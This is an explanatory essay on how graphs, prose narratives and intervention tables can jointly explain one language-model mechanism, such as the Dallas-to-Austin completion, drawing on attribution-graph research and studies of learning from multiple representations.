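# Coordinating Multiple External Representations of a Single Mechanism

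## What it means to show one mechanism in several forms

An external representation is a text, diagram, graph, table or other display outside the head that stands for something. Explanations of how things work usually contain more than one. A biology textbook puts a labelled drawing of the heart beside a paragraph on the path of the blood, and a repair manual pairs an exploded view with numbered steps. Researchers who study the insides of language models (the systems behind chatbots, which take in a text and produce a continuation) also often publish a graph, a written account and experimental results to explain a single thing that a model did.

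Take one small fact. Given the text "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model continues with "Austin". As a graph, simplified nearly to nothing, the mechanism looks like this:

```
Dallas ───> Texas ───┐
                     ├───> Austin
capital ─────────────┘
```

A prose narrative can describe the steps in two sentences. The word "Dallas" switches on a part of the model that stands for Texas. That part and another that stands for "capital" together make "Austin" the most likely next word.

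The experimental form is a table of what happens when somebody interferes with a step. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, did this on Neuronpedia, a public website for inspecting models:

| Change inside the model | Output |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the "Texas" step | Albany |
| Suppress the "capital" step | Texas |
| Add a California feature | Sacramento |

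Albany is the capital of New York. With Texas out of the way, the model still produces a capital, just the wrong state's.

Lin's results come from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew the corresponding graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found the same two hops in Gemma on a reworded prompt, in a joint post from five research organisations in August 2025. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) recovered them in Llama 3.1 8B with an automated method, in *ADAG*. The two hops therefore appear in all three models, but they are only part of the mechanism in Haiku and Gemma, which also have "shortcut" paths from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas. The small graph and the two sentences above leave out these paths.

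Cognitive scientists distinguish the represented world, which is what a display is about, from the representing world, the marks that stand for it. Here the represented world is a computation inside a model, and the arrows, sentences and table rows are three ways of representing it. In *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, Larkin and Simon (1987) call two representations informationally equivalent if a reader could infer all the information in each from the other. The two are also computationally equivalent if whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is quick and easy to infer from the other. A table of coordinates and a plot of the same points are informationally but not computationally equivalent, because a peak or a break in the curve is obvious in the plot but takes work to find in the table.

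The Dallas displays aren't even informationally equivalent, because nobody could derive "Albany" from the graph. This difference is one reason to combine them. Combining them can also rule out misreadings and let readers construct something that no single display contains.

### Features and the replacement model

The boxes in the Dallas graph are not parts that can be found by inspecting the model directly. A language model processes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention moves information between token positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) uses a large collection of neurons to process information at each position. A graph of these neurons would be hard to interpret because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model has more concepts to represent than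 it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons.

In *Circuit Tracing*, which sets out the method behind the Haiku graph, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) get around this by training a second network to imitate the MLPs. Its units are called features. A feature is a learned unit inside a language model, or inside a model that imitates its parts, that often responds to a recognisable concept, though many features respond to nothing a person can name. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages of text on which it is most active and looking at which next words it promotes. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which only about 235 are active on an average token, and this sparsity makes it feasible for a person to inspect them.

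Replacing the original MLPs with the imitation gives a replacement model, which only roughly matches the original. For an 18-layer research model, the largest replacement picked the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had restricted these prompts to cases where the original was right but not very confident. To study a particular prompt, they therefore correct the replacement by copying the attention patterns from the original model and adding an error term at each layer for whatever the imitation got wrong. The resulting local replacement model reproduces the original's output on that prompt exactly.

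But the match is exact by construction, because the error terms make up whatever difference remains. Agreement on the output is therefore no evidence that the features produce it the same way the original model does.

A prompt that asks for Denmark by analogy (Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to what?) shows how a graph can be easier to read but less accurate. If each feature can write only to its own layer, the graph contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. Ameisen and colleagues prefer features that can write to all later layers, which collapse the path into a few features in the first layer and make the graph much easier to read. But in the longer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features also reinforce each other, and the shorter graph doesn't show this. If this also happens in the original model, the shorter graph is wrong on that point.

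Strictly, the graph describes the local replacement model, while the experiments test the original model. The prose narrative is usually about the original too, but its author wrote it from the graph. The three forms therefore do not strictly share one represented world, and it is a hypothesis that they all describe one mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues present their graphs as hypotheses, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) likewise treats the whole technique as a way to generate them.

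Testing the hypothesis requires an intervention, which is an experiment that changes a feature or group of features inside the original model and measures what happens downstream. Each row of Lin's table after the first describes an intervention.

### How the graph gets its edges

An attribution graph is a diagram for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the candidate outputs. Its edges carry weights, and each weight estimates the direct effect of one node on another. For an edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t*, the weight is

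$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \times w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source (how strongly it is on for this prompt) and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection between the two. The connection strength adds up every direct route from source to target, including routes through attention. Because the local replacement model holds the attention patterns fixed, these effects are linear and simply add. A target feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges, and the feature becomes active if that total clears a threshold.

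Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has four inputs. The numbers are invented:

| Source | Activation | Connection | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "say a capital" feature | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Dallas" feature (shortcut) | 5.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Error term | – | – | −0.2 |

The total is 3.5. Halving the activation of the "Texas" feature reduces its edge to 1.0 and the total to 2.5, but the connection stays at 0.5. On a prompt about Lyon, the "Texas" feature would presumably be inactive and its edge would disappear. "Dallas" is the most active source in the table, yet it has the smallest edge of the three features. An edge weight therefore measures how much a connection contributed on one occasion, which is easy to forget when an arrow joins two boxes with general-sounding names. The joint post by Lindsey and colleagues calls the graphs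 "execution traces" for this reason. A graph of how a model added 57 and 39 doesn't directly show the model's general method of addition.

The next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues want to keep the nodes that matter to the output, including those that matter only by way of other nodes, so they need a measure that follows whole paths. They drop the signs of the edge weights and rescale the inputs to each node so that they sum to 1. In the invented example the four shares come to 0.51, 0.31, 0.13 and 0.05. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If the "Texas" feature takes 0.6 of its own input from "Dallas", then "Dallas" has an indirect influence of 0.51 × 0.6, or about 0.31, on top of its direct 0.13. The shortcut on its own would have made "Dallas" look minor. With *N* as the matrix of all the shares, the sum over paths of every length is

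$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

which a computer can work out in one go. The algorithm then ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones until they account for about 80% of the total. It does the same for the remaining edges, with a cut-off of 98%. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, which documents the open-source version of the software, lists the same two cut-offs as defaults. Nothing deep lies behind them. Ameisen and colleagues say that they picked the values by hand, to keep the important paths and still end up with a graph of manageable size.

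### How much is left after pruning

Before pruning, even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about five-hundredfold, but loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. This is worthwhile, though the graph is still far too large to take in. Ameisen and colleagues report that a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

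Some prompts produce smaller graphs. For one that asks the model to finish an acronym, the default setting kept only 55 nodes, a looser setting kept 236, and a stricter one kept 27. From the largest of these graphs to the smallest, the completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for, fell from 0.87 to 0.58. An author can therefore make the graph smaller, but it will explain less. The graphs in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* span a similar range of sizes, from about 80 nodes after heavy pruning to about 585.

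The graph in a published figure is even smaller, because the researchers group nodes into supernodes, which are sets of nodes they treat as one unit and give one label. In another acronym example, the model has to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features are active on the word "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, it matters only that the word starts with D, and the three features feed the same later nodes, so the researchers group them into one supernode.

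The grouping depends on someone's judgement of what matters, however, and Ameisen and colleagues call it "inherently somewhat subjective". Their figures also leave out parts they consider necessary but boring, such as features that amount to "this is a maths problem". They deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour the final diagrams explain, so the 20% loss covers only pruning and excludes the further loss between the pruned graph and the diagram.

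Labels can also be wrong. While studying addition, the same researchers labeled a feature "the sum ends in 5" when it represented "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9". They caught the mistake by charting the feature's response to every pair of two-digit numbers, a check that isn't possible in most subjects.

Until recently people did nearly all of this grouping and labelling by hand. Arora and colleagues automate it by clustering units that depend on the same input words and push towards the same outputs, then having a language model describe each cluster. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* uses a language model for the grouping too, based on descriptions of the units. This costs 3 to 6 cents for a graph of 80 nodes and 61 cents for one of 585. The resulting supernodes score as well as human ones on automated measures of interpretability, but these measures don't test how well a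 human reader understands them.

A second representation is still needed. The full graph contains too much to read, and the supernode diagram is a few boxes with labels a newcomer can't interpret. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graphs are hard to distil into a story, and that their stories simplify even the limited understanding the graphs contain. The writer has to use prose to pick out a route through the graph and explain what the boxes are. Prose can also describe what can't be drawn in the graph.

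### What the graph leaves out

Anthropic's announcement *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes attribution graphs as a way to "(partially) reveal" the steps that a model took, but their incompleteness is a bigger problem than the bracketed "partially" suggests.

The graph's largest omission is why attention moves information where it does. The method copies the attention patterns and holds them fixed, so the graph shows only that information moved from one position to another. For the Dallas prompt, the graph doesn't show why information about Dallas reaches the end of the prompt, where the model produces "Austin", but this does little harm. On other prompts, the graph leaves out the central part of the explanation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph is essentially an arrow from the earlier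 "Sally" to the later one. Given a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Haiku picks option B, and the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question but doesn't show how the model singled out 1945.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of the gap. They break down each attention score, the number that governs how much one position draws on another, into contributions from pairs of features, with one feature at each position. For the second "Aunt", they found attention components that favour names in general and others that favour names of aunts and uncles. When they removed the aunt-and-uncle feature from the calculation, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and produced generic aunt names. The method does not yet automatically identify why the model did not attend to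 the other positions. More recently, Neuronpedia has added graphs with separate nodes for attention, including a redrawn Dallas graph, for the small open model Qwen3-1.7B. Readers of an attribution graph therefore need to know whether it includes attention nodes.

Error terms hide things differently, because any path traced back to an error node stops there. The node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret it. In the largest version for Haiku, the imitation's normalised error on the MLP outputs is about 22%. The effect varies a lot from prompt to prompt. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a scrambled-spelling request for malware, it refused, and almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. They could see the features involved in the refusal but could not trace what had activated them.

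The standard graph also omits inactive features, although a model's output sometimes depends on a feature being off. For example, Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model gave a confident wrong answer about an unfamiliar person requires knowing why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph leaves them out by default.

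A graph doesn't mark most of these gaps, so a reader can't tell whether an empty space between two boxes means that nothing happens there or that the method can't detect what does. Error nodes do mark some gaps, but the simplified diagrams tend to omit them. The published case studies also come from the prompts for which the graphs gave satisfying insight, which Lindsey and colleagues estimate were about a quarter of those they tried.

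A proper explanation of the Dallas completion therefore includes a diagram of a few boxes, a short narrative and a table of interventions, each of which leaves out different things. The reader has to realise that the box marked "Texas", the phrase "a part of the model that stands for Texas" and the row that ends in "Albany" all concern the same group of features. The harder step is seeing that suppressing those features should weaken the path into "Austin" and leave the path from "capital" alone. Researchers who study learning call this translation, which means working out which part of one representation corresponds to which part of another, and what a change in the first implies for the second. The practical question is how to choose, write and arrange the three representations so that a reader can translate between them and understand that they describe one mechanism.

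## Choosing the representations and giving each a purpose

Ainsworth (2014), in *The multiple representations principle in multimedia learning*, argues that an author choosing representations has to know what each combination is for, and that choosing by form alone, such as putting a picture next to every text, is not enough. Her framework, DeFT (Design, Functions, Tasks), lists three functions. Representations can complement each other, one can constrain how readers interpret another, and readers can combine several to construct an understanding that no single one gives them.

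Readers can benefit from complementary displays without working out how they correspond, but the constraining and constructing functions depend entirely on readers making that connection. An author can simply provide a table for looking up values, but if the table is meant to correct a misreading of a graph, the author has to make sure that readers connect the two.

### The functions and their subclasses

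Ainsworth and Van Labeke, in *Using a Multi-Representational Design Framework to Develop and Evaluate a Dynamic Simulation*, divide the functions further:

| Function | Subclass | What the combination offers | Must readers relate the displays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary processes | Task | Each display makes a different task easy | No |
| | Strategy | Each display suggests a different way to solve a problem | No |
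| | Individual differences | Readers can pick the display that suits them | No |
| Complementary information | Different information | Each display carries facts that the others lack | No |
| | Shared information | The displays overlap, and each adds something | No |
| Constraining | Familiarity | A display that readers know guides them through one that they don't | Yes |
| | Inherent properties | A display that has to be specific settles an ambiguity in another | Yes |
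| Constructing | Abstraction | Readers find what stays the same across displays and form a more general concept | Yes |
| | Extension | Readers carry what they know from a familiar display to a new one | Yes |
| | Relation | Readers connect two displays that they can already read | Yes |

*Applying the DeFT Framework to the Design of Multi-Representational Instructional Simulations* (Van Labeke and Ainsworth, 2001) illustrates complementary processes with software that simulates predators and their prey. Students can read exact population sizes from a table. A graph of the populations over time makes patterns and peaks easy to spot, and a phase plot, which plots one population against the other, shows whether the system is stable. All three can come from the same numbers. A student who wants to know the number of prey in year 12 can read it from the table instead of finding the matching point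 on the phase plot.

Displays carry complementary information when a single display couldn't hold everything or would be too complicated if it did. Ainsworth's running example is a simulation of a moving car, in which distance, velocity and acceleration each have their own numerical display because their units and scales differ.

The same simulation includes an animation of the car to constrain interpretation of the graph by familiarity. Students often read a graph as if it were a picture, taking a hump on a velocity graph for a hill the car is climbing, or a horizontal line for a car standing still. Seeing the car roll steadily forward while the line stays flat gives them a reason to reject the second interpretation. In an algebraic example from Ainsworth and Van Labeke, students rewrite an expression while a program plots the original, the new version and the difference between them. A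 valid step leaves the graph unchanged, so a student who sees the curve move knows that the algebra is wrong.

Constraint by inherent properties, or specificity, doesn't require either display to be familiar. The sentence "the knife is beside the fork" leaves open which side the fork is on, but a drawing has to show it on one side or the other. Adding the drawing rules out the wrong arrangement for readers who realise that it shows the same table as the sentence. However, an illustrator who doesn't know where the fork was still has to draw it somewhere, and readers will probably take the guess for a fact.

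Two graphs of the car's motion illustrate all three kinds of construction. The slope of the distance graph at any moment equals the height of the velocity graph. A student who can already read both graphs and then notices this has related them. A student who could read only the distance graph, and uses it to learn to read the velocity graph, has extended that knowledge. A student who concludes that any changing quantity has a rate of change, which can itself be plotted, has made an abstraction that leads toward calculus. The displays are the same in each case, so the subclass depends on what the reader already knows, and an author can't guarantee that the displays will serve the intended function.

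### Evidence for complementing

Different displays make different tasks easy, which is the best-supported claim in the framework. In an experiment by Bibby and Payne (1993), which Ainsworth recounts, people learned to operate a simple device. Those who studied tables and diagrams later identified faulty components faster than those who studied the same information as verbal rules, but the people who studied the rules were faster at finding misaligned switches. These effects appeared even when people could no longer see the displays.

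The layout of a picture can have a similar effect. Schnotz and Kuerschner (2008) taught people about time around the world with either a rectangular picture, which laid the earth out along a time axis, or a circular one. The rectangle led to better answers about time differences and the circle to better answers about travelling round the globe, with neither better overall.

Both experiments compare formats with each other, so they don't establish that readers do better with several at once. Hegarty and Just (1993) tested this more directly by giving people a drawing of a pulley system, a description of it, or both. People who had both scored higher on questions about how the system moves, but not on questions about how its parts are arranged. This makes sense, since a still drawing shows the arrangement but not the motion.

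The largest effect comes from algebra word problems. Tabachneck, Koedinger and Nathan (1994) found that each representation learners produced for themselves went with a different strategy. According to Ainsworth and Van Labeke, learners who used several representations, and so several strategies, were about twice as effective as those who used only one. Every strategy had weaknesses, which learners could get round by switching. But the learners chose their own methods, so part of the difference may reflect who switched and on which problems, and an author who supplies three ready-made displays shouldn't expect the same gain.

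Readers also have to pick the right display for the question. Stieff, Hegarty and Deslongchamps (2011) gave chemistry students an equation, a worked numerical example, a graph and a ball-and-stick model of the same molecular system. Most students chose sensibly between the model and the graph, but they rarely used the equation, even where it would have helped. An author therefore cannot assume that readers will consult a display just because it is there.

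### Evidence for constraining and constructing

Real-time graphing provides the standard evidence for constraint by familiarity. In studies by Mokros and Tinker (1987) and Brasell (1987), children controlled a physical event while a computer graphed it. After periods ranging from a single lesson to three months, the children understood motion better and made fewer errors such as confusing a graph's slope with its height. The researchers credited the pairing of a live experience with an abstract graph, but the children's control over the event may also have helped.

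Scheiter and colleagues (2009) showed students a simplified film of cell division to help them interpret a realistic one, but the combination did not improve learning. Ainsworth suggests that the simplified film may have been enough for the task, so students did not need to interpret the realistic one, or that students may not have seen how the two films corresponded. The result fits either explanation, but the remedy would be to drop a display in the first case and to help readers connect the displays in the second.

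A familiar display can also introduce errors. The car animation encourages students to draw on their experience of real cars, which slow down because of friction, but the simulation has no friction. Students who rely on the animation may therefore expect a slowdown that the graphs don't show.

Ainsworth calls the evidence for the constructing function "elusive". There is plenty of evidence that experts coordinate representations fluently, but it doesn't show that coordinating them produces expertise. Kozma (2003), for example, observed professional chemists moving between spectra, text and their own diagrams as they worked, while students focused on the surface features of one display at a time. The chemists may be able to coordinate these displays because they already understand the chemistry.

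Experiments that give novices several displays have had mixed results. Van der Meij and de Jong (2006, 2011) built a simulation about moments, the turning effects of forces, with concrete animations tied to equations and graphs. Students learned more about the subject and got better at seeing similarities across the displays, but showed little sign that they could apply this elsewhere or turn one representation into another. In Ainsworth's terms, the simulation had constrained interpretation without producing deeper understanding. Olympiou, Zacharias and de Jong (2012) had more success with ray diagrams and simulated optical equipment. The additional representation improved learning of difficult concepts, but not of simple ones.

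A real effect would be hard to detect for at least two reasons. Construction requires readers to translate between displays, which novices often fail to do, so many participants never reach the stage at which a benefit could appear. The experiments also tend to be short, and Ainsworth suspects that too many of them record people learning to read the displays, before they can learn anything from them. It would be unwise to conclude that readers can't construct new understanding this way, but an author who depends on it is taking a risk.

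### Dividing the information and deciding how many displays to use

Once an author knows what readers need to find out, they can put the information in a single complex display or divide it among several simple ones. Two studies by Ainsworth and her colleagues had different results.

Ainsworth, Bibby and Wood (1997) taught primary school children to estimate the answers to calculations. The children received feedback on whether their estimates were too high or too low, and by how much. Some children saw both kinds of feedback combined in a single display, while others saw each kind in its own simpler display. The children with separate displays improved faster.

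Ainsworth and Peevers (2003) asked people to find the best way to operate a complex device. The instructions came as text, tables or diagrams, in either one complex representation or four simpler ones. People given the single representation were more likely to find the optimal solution, as were people given text. Both groups also spent significantly longer studying the instructions.

The tasks probably explain the difference. A child can first work out that an estimate was too high and then look at how far off it was. Operating the device well required combining the pieces of information, so people who received them separately had to put them together themselves. Ainsworth therefore suggests separate displays for information that readers can use one piece at a time, and fewer, more complex displays for information that they have to combine. She also warns that there is too little research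 for firm conclusions. The extra study time also complicates the device experiment, because some of the benefit may have come from reading more carefully.

She advises using only as many displays as the purpose requires. The reader must learn each display's conventions, and when displays are used to constrain interpretation or construct understanding, the reader must also learn how they relate to each other.

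Two recent meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, provide a check on this advice. They report Hedges' g, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations. Rexigel, Kuhn and colleagues (2024), in *The More the Better?*, reviewed 46 studies in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Students who learned with more than two representations did slightly better than those who learned with two (g = 0.118), about enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 55th. They also had lower cognitive load, the demand on working memory, and this difference was larger (g = 0.324). Learning times did not differ notably. So additional representations don't automatically overload students. The benefits depended mainly on whether students received appropriate support.

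Liu, Ji and Guo (2026), in *Are All Domains the Same?*, compared multiple representations with a single one in mathematics. Across 15 studies the average effect was g = 0.286 in favour of multiple representations, but the individual results varied widely, and 29 of the 106 measured effects were negative. Broken down by the number of types of representation, the effects were:

| Types of representation | Studies | Effect compared with one type (g) |
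|---|---|---|
| Two | 9 | 0.169 |
| Three | 6 | 0.609 |
| Four | 2 | 0.064 |

The differences between the rows do not establish three as the ideal number, because they were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons that Liu and colleagues made, and only two studies used four types. Neither meta-analysis establishes how many representations an author should use. They do suggest that a well-supported third display can be worth including, but that the average gain from going beyond two is small.

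### Pairing text with a graphic or with something similar

Many theories of learning from text and pictures predict an advantage for combining them. According to these theories, people process words and pictures in separate channels of working memory, each with limited capacity, so a text and a picture use both channels, while a text and an equation must share one. Ainsworth's framework makes no such general prediction. A text and an equation can be a good pair if they serve different purposes.

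Malone, Altmeyer and colleagues compared the two kinds of pair in a preregistered experiment with 42 people, most of them university students (*Homogeneous and heterogeneous multiple representations in equation-solving problems*). Each problem was a small system of equations with one unknown. It could appear as text, as equations, or as a picture of a hanging mobile with discs of three sizes, in which each balanced branch stood for one equation. Participants saw one, two or all three representations and had to find the missing disc.

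Participants solved slightly more problems with several representations than with one. They were faster and reported less mental effort with combinations that included the picture than with text and equations, but they were no more accurate. Eye tracking showed that they largely neglected the text. They were also faster with the picture alone than with text and equations together, so the time saved may have come from having an easy picture rather than from combining representations.

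Text mattered much more in an earlier experiment by Ott and colleagues (2018), which Malone and colleagues set out to replicate. On problems in propositional logic, text with a formula was as useful as text with a graphic. A formula with a graphic was no better than text or a formula alone, and readers looked at the text most. The graphics alone did not contain enough information to solve the problems, whereas the mobile did.

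Mixing types of representation can also be worse than using one type. When Ainsworth, Bibby and Wood (2002) taught children estimation, those given two pictures or two mathematical displays improved, while those given a picture with a mathematical expression did not. Van Labeke and Ainsworth point out that multimedia designers often favour the mixed combination.

The pooled results in mathematics also count against adding pictures for their own sake. Liu and colleagues found a benefit from adding words to whatever representation students already had (g = 0.425), but none from adding only a graphic (g = −0.035). Unlike the comparison by number, this one held up after the correction. In one experiment they review, students learning probability did better with text and equations than with tree diagrams and equations, possibly because the text presented the steps in order, while a tree diagram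 leaves the order implicit. An attribution graph has the same weakness, since it shows all its paths at once without marking where a newcomer should start.

### One mental model or several

Researchers disagree about whether a reader who studies several displays ends up with one mental representation or several. One view is that the reader builds a single integrated mental model of how the mechanism works, which need not resemble any of the displays. In Mayer's cognitive theory of multimedia learning, people first form a verbal and a pictorial model and then integrate them with what they already know. In Schnotz's integrated model of text and picture comprehension, words and pictures contribute to one coherent model from the start. Researchers who see thinking as grounded in perception and action often hold instead that people keep several representations, each tied to the format in which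 they met it, and draw on or recreate them when needed.

Some evidence shows that the format people learn from has lasting effects. In *Construction and interference in learning from multiple representation*, Schnotz and Bannert (2003) randomly assigned 60 university students to learn from a hypertext alone or with one of two kinds of graphics. The structure of the graphics affected the structure of the students' mental models, and graphics that didn't suit the task could interfere with learning. In Bibby and Payne's device experiment, too, the format people had studied still influenced them after it was gone. These results don't show whether people keep separate representations or build a single model shaped by the display they studied, because either could produce the same behavior.

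The two views lead to somewhat different designs. If readers build one model, the author should make the displays easy to merge by using the same parts and names in each. On this view, the displays matter less once readers have built the model, and a reader who has understood the mechanism should be able to answer questions in any format. If readers keep several representations, the author should keep every display available, since readers will return to the one that fits their question. In that case, a reader who answers a question about the prose well may still be unable to use the graph.

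Writers can easily follow both sets of advice in an explanation that people consult on a page or screen, because consistent names help on either view and the displays can stay where they are. Both views also imply that a badly structured graphic does harm even when the text beside it is correct, because readers may later reason with its structure.

### Assigning the functions for a model mechanism

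The Dallas completion is small enough to work the choice through. Suppose the author has an attribution graph with its main supernodes, a short prose narrative and a table of interventions, all from the same model. No experiment has established the best division of labour for this case, so the assignment below applies the findings on students by analogy. It starts from what a reader might want to know:

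| Reader's question | Where to find the answer |
|---|---|
| Which parts feed into "Austin"? | Graph |
| Is there a route from "Dallas" that avoids "Texas"? | Graph, if the author kept the shortcut |
| Which input contributed most on this prompt? | Graph, if it shows the weights |
| What does the box marked "Texas" stand for? | Prose |
| Where should I start, and what did the method leave out? | Prose |
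| What does the original model produce without the "Texas" step? | Interventions |
| Would the later steps work for another state? | Graph and interventions together |

The graph is well suited to questions about connections. All the arrows into a box meet there, so readers can see its inputs at a glance instead of collecting them from several sentences in a paragraph. But they can see only the connections the author has drawn. The small Dallas graph has no arrow for the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". Adding it would make the figure less tidy, but readers need it to judge whether the model really depends on "Texas".

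Ainsworth reports Zhang's (1996) analysis that the scale of a display should match the scale of the information it shows. Edge weights are quantities, so if every arrow has the same width, readers see only that a connection exists and have to remember or look up how strong it is. Varying the width would fix this. The reverse mistake is to put "Texas" twice as far from "Austin" as "capital" just to fit the space. Distance on a page is also a quantity, and readers may try to interpret it.

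Prose suits questions about meaning and order, and it can express things that are awkward to draw. For example, a graph has no ordinary way to show that something did not happen, but a sentence can state that a feature was inactive. Prose can also state that the method copied the attention patterns without explaining them, or that the author is unsure of a label.

The intervention table contains information that the other two representations don't. From the edge weights, a reader can work out that removing "Texas" should make "Austin" less likely, but not that "Albany" will take its place. A table also suits this information because the reader wants to look up the result of a particular change.

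#### What constrains what

So far, each display complements the others, and readers could use them separately. Using the displays to constrain how readers interpret one another requires more care, because which of the three readers can use to correct a misreading of another varies.

For newcomers, the familiar language of the prose constrains how they interpret the graph. They may read the arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" as "and then" if they know flowcharts, or as "is a city in" if they know concept maps. A sentence explaining that the arrow stands for an estimated contribution on this one prompt rules out both readings. A researcher who reads such graphs every day doesn't need that sentence and may find it distracting. The prose can also mislead, as the car animation does. "The model works out that Dallas is in Texas" is easy to understand, but it suggests a person reasoning deliberately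 along a single route.

The graph constrains the prose because it is more specific. The statement that "Texas" and "capital" together produce "Austin" doesn't settle whether "Dallas" also contributes directly, whereas a graph either has an arrow from "Dallas" to "Austin" or doesn't. But like the illustrator with the fork, whoever draws a graph has to commit to something even when the evidence is incomplete, and readers will tend to take a missing arrow to mean that there is no connection. The graph is therefore a good constraint only on the connections it shows, unless the prose explains what a missing arrow means.

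The interventions limit how readers can interpret the labels. In Lin's experiment, suppressing the box marked "Texas" led the model to produce "Albany", which is still a capital. This suggests that the box supplies the state and other parts of the model deal with capitals. If the box held the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, suppressing it should have left the model unable to name a capital. The row in which suppressing "capital" yields "Texas" also supports this interpretation.

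In a classroom simulation like the one with the car, a single set of equations drives every display, so the displays agree by design and an apparent conflict means that the student has misread something. In the Dallas case, the graph describes a replacement model while the interventions act on the original, so if they conflict, either the reader or the author may have made a mistake. The experiments on constraint don't cover this situation. An author should tell readers that properly done interventions are stronger evidence than the graph of what the original model does.

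#### What readers can construct

Besides providing a check, one row of Lin's table can help readers form an abstraction. In that row, adding a California feature makes the model answer "Sacramento". On its own, this result covers only one prompt, and the graph covers only one case, in which the state was Texas. Readers who combine the two can infer that the model has a step that represents some state, and that later steps find that state's capital.

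This idea is probably the most valuable thing to learn from the whole explanation, but it depends on the function with the weakest evidence. It also rests on a single substitution, so it is a hypothesis until somebody tries more states. Stating the idea in the prose and supporting it with the graph and the table is safer than leaving readers to discover it, because those who miss the connection will still know the claim.

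The same analysis should determine how information is divided among the representations. Someone who only wants the model's new answer can read it from a separate table. But someone checking that suppressing "Texas" weakens "Austin" and does not affect the "capital" path needs to see the position of each box and the measured change in its activity at the same time. This task resembles the device experiment more than the estimation lessons, which is a reason to put those measurements and the boxes in one display.

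#### When a fourth display is worth adding

A fourth display should give readers an answer they need and can't get, or can get only very slowly, from the first three. For the Dallas prompt, a bar chart of the same four intervention results would fail this test because it would repeat the table, and readers would have to work out that it did.

It is harder to decide whether to include a list of the passages on which the "Texas" feature is most active. The list adds the evidence for the feature's label, but most readers want to know what the label means and will accept it. For them, the list is one more thing to connect to the other representations. A reviewer whose job is to question the label does need the list, so it could be available on request.

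For some mechanisms the additional display is essential. One example is the chart that exposed the wrong label on an addition feature, because readers can see the corrected pattern much faster in the chart than in a description. An explanation of the Aunt Sally prompt needs a display of the attention computation, but it could probably omit most of the original graph, which would keep the number of displays at three.

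## Finding out where readers fail to connect representations

The constraining and constructing functions work only for readers who translate between the displays. Studies since the 1980s have found that many students don't do this, even after months of practice. The failure is easy to miss because people who never connect two displays can still do well on questions about the subject.

### The tasks a reader faces

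Ainsworth and Van Labeke list what people must do when they meet a new set of displays. They must learn each format, which for a graph means knowing what the axes, lines and labels stand for and how to find information such as a slope or a maximum. They must also relate each display to its subject. A reader who wants a car's speed from a graph of distance against time needs the slope of the line, but children often read its height instead. When several displays are available, readers must choose one that suits their question and translate between the displays.

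For the Dallas explanation, the tasks look like this:

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Learn each format | An arrow stands for an estimated direct effect on this one prompt |
| Relate it to the subject | The box marked "Texas" stands for a group of features that were active on the prompt |
| Choose between formats | The intervention table, unlike the graph, has the model's output without the "Texas" step |
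| Translate | The row for suppressing "Texas" concerns the box marked "Texas", so the arrow from that box to "Austin" should weaken and the arrow from "capital" should not |

Translation, or relating one representation to another, is the only task specific to combining representations. A reader with a single graph still has to learn its format and relate it to the subject. Choosing a representation requires at least two, but readers can ignore the rest once they have chosen, so they could choose sensibly every time without ever translating.

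The work of relating displays also grows faster than the number of displays. Two displays make one pair, three make three pairs, and four make six. For this reason, Ainsworth (1997) warns in *Designing and Evaluating Multi-Representational Learning Environments for Primary Mathematics* that the demands on learners don't simply add up. Each pair also has two directions. Janvier (1987), whose analysis Ainsworth recounts, treats sketching a graph from a description and describing what a graph shows as separate, complementary skills. With the Dallas displays, a reader may have to predict from the graph what an intervention will do or work out which arrows could account for a surprising output, and being able to do one doesn't guarantee being able to do the other.

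### Why newcomers find translation hard

Someone who already understands a mechanism can use that understanding to match the parts of one display to the parts of another. A mechanic who knows what an alternator does, and roughly where it sits, can find it on a wiring diagram and in a photograph of the engine. Newcomers can't do this, because the displays are supposed to teach them the mechanism. They need some understanding of the mechanism to be sure of the correspondences that would help them understand it.

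Readers can always fall back on appearance when matching representations. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) found that beginners tend to classify physics problems by surface features, such as a pulley, while experts classify them by the underlying principle. Two displays of one mechanism often look very different, so a reader who relies on appearance can miss a real correspondence and accept a false one.

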